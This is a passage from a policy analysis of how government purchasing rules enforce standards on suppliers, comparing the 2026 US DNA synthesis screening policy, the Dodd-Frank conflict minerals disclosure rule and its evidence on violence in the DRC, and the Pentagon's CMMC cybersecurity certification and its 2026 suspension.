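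On this reading, the policy permits a split offering, which is more tempting if the supplier can easily tell customers apart. It could ask each customer to tick a box if it receives federal life-sciences money, which is easier than tracing which grant pays for which order. The customer would have a strong reason to answer truthfully because it bears the penalty. The duty also appears to fall on the funded institution, since recipients must buy from Adherent Suppliers according to both summaries. If the duty covers everything a university buys, the rule applies to more orders, but the supplier can also sort its customers by name.

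Other costs favour screening everyone. Some screening software is free, and running it on more orders should cost little compared with having experts review the matches. Many large companies screened all their customers before any rule required it, and would have to build a new process to stop. Most suppliers that already screen will probably keep screening private customers. But this depends on habit and cost, which could change if a cheaper competitor began taking those customers.

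### How much of the market the rule reaches

Estimates of the federal share cover research, not DNA sales. Hopkins cites an estimate that 75% of US life-sciences research is federally funded. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts the share of US human-pathogen research without federal funding at 25%. Because the two figures add up to 100%, they may come from one estimate applied to differently defined fields, so they should not count as independent support.

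The federal share of DNA purchases is probably lower than 75%, because pharmaceutical companies are among the main buyers and pay for much of their research themselves. The US makes about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, according to Hopkins. Even if 75% of those were federally funded, the rule would cover only about 22% to 30% of purchases worldwide.

Suppliers will differ greatly from this average. A company that sells mainly to American universities may get most of its revenue from covered buyers, while one that sells mainly to European drug makers may get almost none from them. In the worked example above, a company with a covered share of 25% would join the scheme, but would screen everyone only if handling covered and other buyers separately was expensive enough. Epstein and colleagues expected that a requirement from the National Institutes of Health alone would lead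 almost all companies to meet the standard, because that agency distributes most federal life-sciences funding. This is plausible for companies with American academic customers, but they could meet the standard for those customers without applying it to everyone.

Hopkins points out that major Chinese providers, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, also belong to the consortium and attest to screening. This fits the idea that access to American customers spreads screening abroad, although the companies may also have joined for their reputation.

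Screening looks less common if one counts suppliers instead of sales. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide, about one in ten, have publicly identifiable screening. This is compatible with the consortium's estimated 80% share, because a few large companies can account for most of the volume, and some of the other providers may screen without advertising it. But a malicious buyer whom the large companies refuse needs only one small supplier that doesn't screen. A purchasing rule has the most influence over suppliers that do a lot of business under it, and these may not be the ones that worry security experts most.

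*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, proposes goals for 2030. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

### Objections to the policy

Most critics of the policy regard it as an improvement but object to what it leaves out. Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, and Esvelt expects the policy to make misuse harder.

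The rule's main gap is that it does not cover private buyers. Suppliers with mixed customers may screen everyone, but the rule does not affect companies that sell only to private customers. Such companies can also gain from staying outside the scheme. Zakaria and colleagues describe a free-rider problem in which suppliers that screen little or not at all may offer lower prices and faster delivery. According to NTI, the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip safeguards. The rule helps responsible firms by giving them a protected group of customers, but private customers who dislike checks can still go elsewhere.

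Laboratories need a public list of certified suppliers to know where they may buy, but the list also makes it easier to work out which suppliers have not been certified. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which providers might let an order through. A law that bound every supplier to the same rules would ease this tension.

Esvelt also worries that someone could divide an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Lowering the threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50 makes this harder but not impossible. The 2024 framework would have required suppliers, from October 2026, to look for dangerous combinations across multiple orders. That helps when the orders go to one company, but comparing orders between companies requires a shared body. The Harvard biologist George Church proposed one as early as 2004, a clearinghouse that would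 look for related orders from other sellers. Direct reporting to federal authorities partly fills this role, but only for orders that a screener has already flagged.

Benchtop machines already in laboratories are another gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers only new machines, and that it encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks. The problem should shrink as old machines wear out, though this could take years. Church's proposal would also have licensed the chemicals that synthesizers use, which could have extended oversight to machines already sold.

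The policy gives NIST a great deal of work but no guaranteed funding. NTI quotes the text as making the institute's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money will arrive in time. Hopkins is more reassuring, noting that NIST has spent several years developing benchmarks for screening tools, with encouraging results. Still, the lack of guaranteed funding may be the most serious practical objection to the policy. A laboratory can buy only from Adherent Suppliers, and a supplier needs a verified screener to become one. If NIST verifies screeners late, the government will have to delay the requirement, accept something weaker, or leave laboratories with few places to buy. There is a recent precedent for delay, since the standards and stress tests promised under the Biden order did not appear in time. Esvelt expects the policy to burden universities' biosafety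 officers as well.

Gronvall adds that people can modify DNA without ordering it, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. According to Epstein and colleagues, some experts regard screening requirements as largely performative because institutions that receive federal money already oversee their researchers. If that is right, the rule mainly checks people who were already supervised and misses those who were not. But that is also a reason to cover private buyers, who may have no such institution overseeing them.

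### Laws that would bind every supplier

Two bills in Congress would make screening mandatory for suppliers, who can now choose whether to do it. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen for sequences of concern and check that customers who order them are legitimate. The Department of Commerce would list the sequences. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*.

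NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the session that begins in January 2027. Its preferred version would also cover resellers and sales to foreign customers, give Commerce one year to write binding rules, and have NIST test screening tools against AI-designed sequences.

The industry largely supports such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June 2026 whose signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The manufacturers' position fits the lobbying pattern that Vogel found among carmakers. Voluntary screening and the funding condition may have made a law more likely by creating companies that want one, though the letter alone is not enough to tell how much either contributed.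 Hopkins warns that the rules could entrench large companies, which can comply more easily, and suggests that a competitive market in outside screening services would help small suppliers.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, resembles the American standard. It asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and to have customers update their details every 18 months. The guidance describes screening as a way to address misuse while supporting legitimate work, but compliance is voluntary and no funding condition like the American one backs it. A New Zealand bill would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

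The European Union has chosen direct regulation. Its proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would require all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders and verify that customers who want sequences of concern are legitimate. Member states would audit providers according to risk, with penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Hopkins expects adoption in 2027. A supplier that sells in both the EU and the United States would then have to screen its European orders by law and some of its American orders as a condition of the buyer's funding. Unless Congress acts, private American buyers would be the main group in those two markets that the supplier could still serve without checks.

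## Conflict minerals and the duty to trace and disclose

The trace-and-disclose rule for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold comes from Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. Unlike the DNA rule, it does not ban any purchases. Congress hoped disclosure would reduce the income that armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) get from mines, such as the fees they charge miners for access.

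For the law to work, smelters had to accept audits, manufacturers had to favour the audited smelters, and violence had to fall as armed groups lost money. There is good evidence that smelters accepted audits, fair evidence that manufacturers favoured the audited smelters, and poor evidence that violence fell.

### What a company has to do

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US public companies, issued a detailed rule to implement the law in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) explains that the rule covers companies that file regular reports with the SEC, including foreign ones, if any of the four metals is necessary to a product they make. Hiring another firm to do the manufacturing does not exempt a company.

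The company begins with a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", which usually means asking its suppliers whether its metals came from the DRC or its nine neighbours. If the company finds no reason to think they did, or learns that they came from scrap, it describes the inquiry on a short form and stops. Otherwise it has to carry out due diligence by tracing the metals back along the supply chain and checking whether they benefited armed groups. It then files a fuller "conflict minerals report" with the SEC and posts it on its website.

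A company breaks no rule by reporting bad news, so the pressure has to come from the people who read the reports. One of the law's sponsors hoped that consumers and investors would use them to make better decisions. *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* notes that few studies have tested whether such disclosures put any pressure on companies. Some of the best evidence that they do is in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov, Han and colleagues, 2024), which found that companies sourced more responsibly when their disclosures attracted more public attention. Business customers matter too. An industry source told GAO that companies keep reporting partly because they fear losing business.

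### Why smelters became the place to check

A phone maker is usually many steps away from a mine. GAO reports that a company may have about 1,000 suppliers across the tiers of its supply chain. A Congolese official put the number of mines for the four conflict minerals in the DRC at 4,000 to 5,000. But the ore has to pass through one of a relatively small number of smelters or refiners. Smelting also mixes ore from different mines, so the smelter is the last place where anyone can easily match the metal to records of where it came from.

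The best-known audit programme is the industry-run Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. Independent assessors examine a smelter's management and sourcing, and the programme lists the smelters that conform. A manufacturer sends its suppliers a standard form asking which smelters they use, then compares the names with the list. The smelters can rely on "bag-and-tag" schemes, in which workers seal ore from an approved mine in a bag with an identifying tag.

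The SEC gave companies a reason to use these audits. It explained that a company can believe a supplier's statement about origin if a recognised industry group has designated the smelter "conflict-free" based on an independent audit. About 79% of companies that filed in 2023 used data from an audit programme.

The Enough Project says that more than 75% of the world's smelters and refiners for the four metals have passed outside audits, according to Supply Chain Connect's *New Call to Reverse the Conflict Minerals Disclosure Mandate*. The figure is undated and comes from a supporter of the law, but other evidence also suggests that the audits affected purchases. Baik and colleagues found that demand for metals from certified smelters rose after the law took effect, and one company in GAO's study had removed every non-conforming smelter from its supply chain.

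Some smelters have since left the audit programmes. They argue that they don't need to take part because many of their direct customers are not subject to the SEC rule. A smelter has little to gain from an audit if only a small share of its customers is subject to the rule.

### What companies were able to find out

GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 disclosures that companies filed in 2023, which gives estimates accurate to within about 10 percentage points. About 63% of companies reached a preliminary determination of origin after their first inquiry. This sounds more informative than it is, because most of them had determined only that their metals *may* have come from the DRC or its neighbours. The full breakdown was:

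| Result of the first inquiry | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| May have come from the region | 47% |
| Did not come from the region | 15% |
| Came from scrap or recycling | 1% |
| Could not tell | 33% |
| No clear answer reported | 4% |

About 94% of companies then carried out due diligence, and 62% of those still could not determine whether their metals came from the region. Only 15% said they could tell whether the metals had financed armed groups, and all of them reported that the metals had not. These reports are not very reassuring, because a company that discovered it had paid a militia would be reluctant to disclose it, and outside audits of the filings are rare.

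About 43% of companies complained that suppliers gave incomplete or inaccurate answers to their surveys. Some suppliers list the smelters behind everything they sell, rather than only those behind the parts a particular customer bought. Audit programmes also limit what they reveal, because smelters regard their sources as commercial secrets. Some programmes publish only a combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. A manufacturer can therefore know that a smelter passed its audit without knowing where the metal in its own products was mined.

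A manufacturer that cannot establish where its tin came from faces few consequences. It can report this, keep buying the tin and report the same thing next year. By contrast, the 2026 policy bars a laboratory from using federal support to buy from a DNA supplier if it cannot establish that the supplier is certified. In a letter to the president, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) quotes the law professor Jeff Schwartz's 2016 conclusion that the filings did not contain enough information for the law to work as intended.

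### The ruling on labels and the weak enforcement

The original rule would also have required a company that could not clear a product to describe it as not "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court held that this requirement violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it made a company tell its customers that its own goods were ethically tainted. The court left most of the rule in place, so the government could still require companies to report where their metals came from. Free speech is one of several legal limits on what a government can demand of a company, including when the government is the customer.

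The SEC's staff then told companies that they did not have to use any of the labels, and that they needed an independent audit of their due diligence only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". No company in GAO's sample used that label, and only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted an audit.

In April 2017 the staff went further and said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that skipped due diligence. This guidance does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still take action. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a law firm's client note, confirms that the relief remained in effect in May 2026, although companies still had to conduct the first inquiry and file the short form.

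The number of filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. Industry sources told GAO that some companies no longer expect a penalty, though SEC officials also cited mergers and companies going private.

About 94% of the companies that filed in 2023 still carried out due diligence, though they could probably have skipped it without consequences. This is surprising because the cheating model above would predict almost no due diligence when the chance of detection and the penalty are both close to zero. The figure overstates compliance because it excludes companies that stopped filing. Still, it suggests that customers and reputation account for much of what companies now do, and the threat of legal action for little of it.

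### Whether violence fell

*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) was the first rigorous attempt to measure the law's effect on violence. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) used a larger set of mining sites and added three more years. *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem, 2023) followed conflict through 2016. In its own analysis, GAO compared territories that the law was likely to affect strongly with others nearby, before and after July 2010, controlling for mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence.

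Baik and colleagues started from 2014, when companies began filing conflict minerals disclosures. According to Altiorem's investor summary, *The real effects of supply chain transparency regulation*, they studied sourcing using 4,082 yearly observations of companies and compared conflict trends in mining and non-mining regions.

| Study | Period after the law | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2011–2012 | More looting of civilians, and battles moved towards gold areas |
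| Stoop and colleagues | 2011–2015 | In territories with an average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28% |
| Bloem | To 2016 | The probability of conflict roughly doubled |
| GAO | July 2010–2022 | No fall in violence. In the average affected territory with gold mines, violence in a given month became 43% to 95% more likely |
| Baik and colleagues | From 2014 | Conflict fell by 34.6% in mining regions of the DRC and its neighbours, but shifted towards gold sites |

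Much of the disagreement comes from the starting date. The studies that count from 2010 include the first years after the law, when buyers were pulling out and few certified sources existed. Baik and colleagues start later, when the audits were working and the worst disruption may have passed. If the law raised violence after 2010, some of the fall after 2014 could be a return to earlier levels. Both findings could then be right, but only the longer comparison shows whether the region is better off than before the law.

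The studies agree that conflict moved towards gold mines and away from mines for the other three minerals. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the SEC rule does not cover. Gold is also valuable in small amounts and easy to smuggle and melt, whereas the other three minerals leave the mine with surrounding rock that helps to identify their origin. An armed group that found tin less profitable could therefore turn to gold, which had fewer covered buyers and almost no tracing.

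The evidence on the other three minerals, tin, tantalum and tungsten, is still disputed. Baik and colleagues found less conflict around those mines. GAO mostly found no reduction, except in the territories with the fewest and the most mines. Armed groups may have lost control of mines but kept fighting, which would partly reconcile the two findings. A 2017 State Department cable reported that tracing schemes had reduced the groups' presence around these mines. But the groups have other income. The M23 rebels, for instance, made an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods across one border crossing. Experts told GAO that minerals help to pay for the conflict but are not its main cause, so even a perfect tracing system might not have brought peace.

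The gains at the mines also did not always last. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tagging scheme had let minerals from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, enter the supply chain with tags from approved mines. United Nations experts reported in December 2023 that due diligence for the three minerals had collapsed in one territory of the eastern province of North Kivu.

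The estimates of harm are also open to challenge. The SEC objected that GAO inferred causation from flawed statistics and blamed the 2012 rule for effects of the 2010 law. GAO replied that companies and governments had begun to react as soon as Congress acted, and that the changes GAO made in response to the SEC's comments did not materially alter the results. A mining ban in the DRC poses a harder problem. Only weeks after the law passed, the country's president announced a ban on mining in three eastern provinces, which lasted from September 2010 to March 2011. GAO and earlier researchers used the ban to help identify the most affected territories, so the effects of the ban and the law are difficult to separate. The ban may have been partly a response to the law, but rule-makers in Washington do not control another government's decisions.

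### Buyers who left the region

The rule's structure gives companies a reason to avoid the DRC. A manufacturer whose metals come from somewhere else can stop after the first inquiry. One that buys from a well-run Congolese mine has to trace the metal, write a longer report and explain to its customers why it buys there. If similar metal is available elsewhere at a similar price, leaving is cheaper, but it does nothing to improve the mine.

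Companies had even more reason to stop buying from the region when the law was new. According to the Enough Project, no certification system before the law distinguished mines controlled by armed groups or the army from other mines. A manufacturer in 2010 had no reliable way to buy responsibly from the DRC. A Rwandan minister later told Congress that the result was an "Africa-free" market rather than a "conflict-free" one. NAM, which opposes the rule, also says that many American companies, their main suppliers and smelter operators decided to buy no minerals from the region.

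Much of the harm fell on miners. According to GAO, Bloem found that the number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that a research group visited between 2009 and 2017 fell by 42% to 51%. Bloem suggests that miners who lost their income had more reason to join armed groups. Parker and Vadheim propose a different link between lost trade and violence, in which armed groups that had lived off the mines turned to looting to replace the money.

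In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), Parker, Foltz and Elsea estimated that the boycott raised the probability of infant death in villages near the affected mines by at least 143%. They found suggestive evidence that mothers were using less health care for their babies. The size of the effect is uncertain because the mining ban overlapped with the boycott, but a loss of health care is plausible in a region with little legitimate work outside mining.

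The withdrawal was neither complete nor permanent. The share of companies reaching a preliminary determination of origin rose by 14 percentage points between 2015 and 2023, and GAO attributes the rise to more companies reporting that their metals may have come from the region. Some of them may just have learned more about their existing suppliers. Still, nearly half of the companies in 2023 thought they might be buying from the DRC or its neighbours, which is hard to reconcile with an "Africa-free" market.

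A rule-maker could reduce this risk by getting a certification system running before the duty begins, so that buyers have an approved local source from the first day. It could also require no more paperwork for a certified supplier in a risky place than for a supplier anywhere else. The DNA policy does the first if NIST verifies screeners in time, but a laboratory may still find it easier to drop a small supplier than to help it qualify.

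### Europe's version and the campaign for repeal

The European Union's Conflict Minerals Regulation, which took effect in January 2021, covers the same four minerals and aims to make importers meet the responsible-sourcing standards of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Most companies that file with the SEC already use the same OECD framework.

The European rule applies to importers of ores and metals. This puts the duty much closer to the smelters than the American rule does, since a company that imports tin has a better chance of learning where it was smelted than one that imports laptops. However, the regulation does not cover metal inside imported finished goods. It applies to conflict-affected and high-risk areas around the world, so a buyer cannot avoid it just by leaving central Africa, though the buyer can still choose a safer region.

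Opponents in the United States want to end or narrow the rule. After the SEC adopted its climate disclosure rules, Commissioner Mark Uyeda cited Section 1502 as a warning. Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End?* quotes his view that "social change through financial disclosure regulation does not usually work". A new argument for repeal emerged in 2025, when the United States helped broker a peace process between the DRC and Rwanda and signed a partnership with the DRC on critical minerals. Opponents say the disclosure rule discourages the investment this diplomacy is meant to attract and leaves the region's mines to Chinese companies.

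Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a repeal bill, H.R. 7085, in January 2026. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 30 to 24 a week later, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934*, 2026). In March it joined the list of bills awaiting a vote by the full House, the latest step the tracker lists. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. In early April, NAM asked the State Department to end the mandate.

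On 2 June, Huizenga and French Hill, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, then wrote to President Trump asking him to terminate the requirements, or at least to revise or waive them, none of which needs a vote. The law allows termination once armed groups no longer benefit from the minerals trade. That would be hard to establish, since Huizenga and Hill complain in their letter that the rule has failed. A waiver requires only a finding that it serves national security, but it would be temporary.

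Cost is the opponents' other main argument. The letter cites an estimate that companies spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply. The estimate's source dates from 2015, so it covers only the early years. The dollar figure averages about $540,000 for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, which is a large sum for reports that often conclude the minerals' origin is unknown. The total is still far below the $9.4 billion to $16 billion that NAM predicted in 2011, though the two estimates may not count the same costs.

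The rule was still in force when companies' latest disclosures were due on 1 June 2026. Ending it would remove the American legal reason for smelter audits, but smelters that supply European importers would still have a reason to take part. Some manufacturers would probably also keep asking for audits because their own customers ask for them.

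## Defence cybersecurity and requirements passed down the contract chain

A defence contractor with poor cybersecurity is supposed to lose the contract, whereas a manufacturer that cannot trace its tin may keep buying it. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, relies on about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many keep sensitive designs on their own networks, so a hacker who cannot get into the Pentagon may try a parts maker instead. Some parts makers sell only to other contractors, and the department reaches them through flow-down clauses, which require contractors to pass requirements on to their suppliers.

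The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors were following existing security rules. In July 2026 it suspended the programme's outside checks, four months before they were due to become a general requirement.

### From the Pentagon to a machine shop

Suppose the department orders a missile from a large prime contractor, which hires a small machine shop to make a bracket. The shop's obligations depend on the information it handles. "Federal contract information" (FCI) is non-public information that the government provides or a contractor produces under the contract, such as a delivery schedule. "Controlled unclassified information" (CUI) is more sensitive and could include a technical drawing of the bracket. If the shop handles neither, CMMC does not apply to it.

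| Level | Information handled | Security requirements | Planned check | Check during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 | The company, every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or, for defence-related CUI, an accredited outside firm, every three years | The company only |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years | Contracts may not require it |

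The 110 requirements at Level 2 come from a NIST standard and include staff training, encryption and control of who can log in. Under the regulation, published online as eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met. A company that meets none scores −203. A score of 88 can earn a conditional pass if the remaining gaps are mostly minor, but the company must then close them within 180 days.

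For the missile contract, a programme manager chooses the level and a contracting officer writes it into the request for bids. Under a 2025 rule in the Federal Register, the officer must look up each bidder in the department's supplier database and may not award the contract to a bidder without a current status at that level.

The prime then has to impose similar requirements on the shop. The standard clause, *Contractor Compliance With the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Level Requirements* (2025), requires the prime to repeat its substance in any subcontract that will involve FCI or CUI. Before awarding the work, the prime must make sure the shop has a current status at the required level and that a senior official there has affirmed its continuing compliance. The shop must renew that affirmation every year. The clause does not require the prime to inspect the shop's network.

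If the shop receives the drawing, it needs at least a Level 2 self-assessment. If the prime's own contract requires an outside assessment, the shop needs one as well. When the shop sends the drawing on to a plating company, it has to impose the same terms, and so on down the chain.

The clause exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are products sold in quantity to the public and supplied to the government unmodified. A maker of standard bolts can therefore sell to the prime contractor without any CMMC status. Other commercial products and services are not exempt. The exemption does little to weaken security, since a bolt maker doesn't need to see the drawing. It also helps the department avoid disputes with suppliers whose covered share may be too small for them to accept its terms.

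Cloud providers follow different rules. If the shop stores the drawing with one, that provider must meet the requirements of FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services, even if it has never dealt with the Pentagon.

CMMC applies only to the computer systems that handle protected information. A shop can keep a protected drawing on a separate network, secure that network, and leave its other computers as they are. This is close to a split offering, and the regulation expressly allows it by excluding physically or logically separated equipment from the assessment.

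Primes have sometimes demanded more than the clause requires. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that primes and some government offices have increasingly imposed Level 2 on small subcontractors whose work does not currently involve CUI. A prime that might need to share a drawing later would rather have a qualified supplier ready, which CSIS compares to buying insurance. The subcontractor bears much of the cost, so the prime has little reason to demand less.

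### How accurate the self-assessments were

Contractors that handle CUI have had to meet the NIST standard since 2017, but for years the department mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general audited nine contractors and found many controls missing, including some of the most basic, as Schoemaker recounts. That audit led to CMMC. In a 2022 review of ten research contractors, the inspector general found all ten in violation, according to CSIS.

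Schoemaker also cites a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers. About 70% claimed compliance based on a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements, so at least four in five of the claims were wrong.

These figures are not a reliable estimate of how often contractors in general misreport, because the audits were small and inspectors may choose contractors they already doubt. It is also much clearer that contractors fall short than by how much, since one that meets 109 of the 110 requirements is still in violation. Another 2022 report covered audits of 117 suppliers and found hundreds of unmet requirements, which is fewer than nine per supplier if "hundreds" means less than a thousand. But GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* quotes a commentator who said that government assessors tell contractors with high scores that their real scores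 are 100 or 150 points lower, and a contractor 150 points short has barely started to meet the requirements.

The evidence is good enough to reject self-attestation as proof of compliance, but it doesn't show that outside assessors would have been accurate. The company pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient, though a lenient assessor risks losing its accreditation. None of these audits had government inspectors re-examine a random sample of both self-assessed and certified companies, which a fair comparison would require.

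The first version of CMMC would have required outside audits of 221,286 vendors. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private assessors would decide who could bid for government work, which he considered the government's job. After this and other criticism, the department cut the number to 78,085 and strengthened its oversight of the assessors.

### The suspension of July 2026

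The department began with self-assessments on 10 November 2025. Phase 2, due a year later, would have made outside assessments a normal condition of contracts involving defence-related CUI. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 and set up a task force to review the programme within 60 days.

During the suspension, contracts may require only self-assessments, according to *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Contracting officers must remove demands for outside assessments from current requests for bids as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts at the next option or scheduled amendment. The 110 requirements still apply. The Department of War says on its programme page that it will enforce them through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

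Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that high compliance costs, a severe shortage of assessors and complex timelines were driving small businesses and new entrants out of defence work, according to MeriTalk, a government technology outlet. In the earlier model, these firms were choosing to refuse. That is a serious problem for a buyer that wants more suppliers, and Davies wrote in the suspension memo that the programme was "structurally incompatible" with rapidly expanding the defence industry.

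The argument about cost is weaker than it looks. The Pentagon had estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance much higher, at up to about $594,000, but its estimate for a company that assesses itself is $388,600, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm. On these figures, dropping the outside assessment saves only about a third of the total. Much of the rest pays for security that contractors with CUI should have had since 2017.

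A small firm may still struggle to pay for compliance. Companies on cost-reimbursement contracts can charge some of these expenses to the government, but those on fixed-price contracts must build them into future bids. A company seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can compete, so established contractors that already comply have an advantage. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans to cover the initial expense, and several states already offer grants.

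The shortage of assessors was a better reason to delay. By December 2025 the programme had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. If 78,085 suppliers each needed a new certificate every three years, each firm would have to complete more than five assessments a week. The planned phase-in would have spread out the first wave, and another 28 firms were at earlier stages of approval, but the gap was still very large. GAO had warned in March 2026 that the department had not worked out what to do if capacity fell short. Officials planned to rely on waivers, which GAO thought could undermine the programme if they became common.

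The department then asked industry for its views. According to the trade outlet DefenseScoop, Davies reported more than 1,100 responses, and more than half supported the pause. Many respondents would have had to pay for assessments, so this support is unsurprising and less useful than what they said about their costs. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* (2026), a security company's summary of reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information needed protection. Some also objected to the price of outside assessments, but pausing those assessments does not address most of the other complaints.

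The department is partly to blame for the confusion over what needs protection. The 2019 audit found government documents without the markings contractors need to handle them correctly. A flow-down clause that depends on the type of information cannot work well if the buyer does not label its information. Missing labels also give a cautious prime contractor another reason to impose Level 2 on all its subcontractors.

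Primes may still ask subcontractors for outside certification, since the suspension limits what government contracts can require and does not appear to restrict what primes ask for privately. There is little evidence on how many do. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, an accounting firm's client note, reports that assessors are still booking and carrying out assessments, and predicts that certification will still help contractors stand out. Some of the companies being assessed may be finishing what they had already paid for, and BDO has an interest in compliance work continuing. If demand holds up over the next year or so, that would suggest primes value the certificate for their own protection.

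Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force proposed several short- and medium-term steps in October. According to Hive Systems, the options included clearer marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security schemes, and a narrower restart of Phase 2. As of 30 October, less than two weeks before Phase 2 was originally due to start, no changes had been approved and no new start date had been set.

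### Penalties for a false score

With outside assessments on hold, the False Claims Act is the main threat to a contractor that exaggerates its security. Lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the pause may increase contractors' exposure under the act. One reason is that an outside assessor might have caught a wrong score before the company used it to win work, whereas now the first person to notice may be an employee with a financial incentive to report it.

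MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts defence contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million in 2025 after giving the department a score of 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant it hired later told it that the true score was −142, but MORSE did not correct the figure for almost a year, by which time it had received a government subpoena. The Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled for $875,000 the same year over allegations that included a false score. Larger contractors have paid more. Aerojet Rocketdyne settled for $9 million in 2022, and Raytheon and a successor business settled for $8.4 million in 2025. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* points out that liability in such cases comes from the false certification, whether or not anyone breaks into the network.

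A small company that lies about compliance might save the whole $388,600 cost of complying. If the penalty is $875,000, lying saves money on average unless the chance of getting caught is above about 44%. A penalty of $4.6 million lowers that threshold to about 8%. This comparison is rough, because settlements depend on the value of the contracts, and a company that is caught also pays its lawyers and may lose future work. Still, a handful of settlements among tens of thousands of contractors suggests that the yearly chance of detection is low. The act probably deters large contractors more, because they have more employees who might report them and more federal revenue at stake.

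The act also deters lying better than carelessness, since it covers only knowing falsehoods. The government's case against MORSE was much stronger once the consultant had told the company its real score. A contractor that suspects its score is low may therefore prefer not to hire a consultant. The act does treat deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, but these are harder to prove than receipt of a written warning.

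### Cloud services and commercial software

The federal government has had more lasting success with outside assessment of cloud services through FedRAMP, which began with a 2011 memorandum from the White House budget office. Agencies were already treating it as a requirement when Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

Under FedRAMP, an outside assessor examines a particular cloud service and reports to both the company and the government, but a government official decides whether to authorise the service. This avoids Kendall's objection to CMMC. Other agencies can reuse an authorisation, so one expensive assessment can let a company sell to much of the federal government. There are also far fewer cloud services to assess than defence suppliers. Schoemaker regards the number of audits and the government's control over the final decision as the critical differences between the two schemes.

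FedRAMP approval applies to a service rather than a whole company, so a supplier can build a separate version for the government. Amazon and Microsoft both sell government clouds alongside their ordinary ones. Some security improvements probably reach all their customers, because maintaining two versions of everything is wasteful, but FedRAMP does not require them to be shared.

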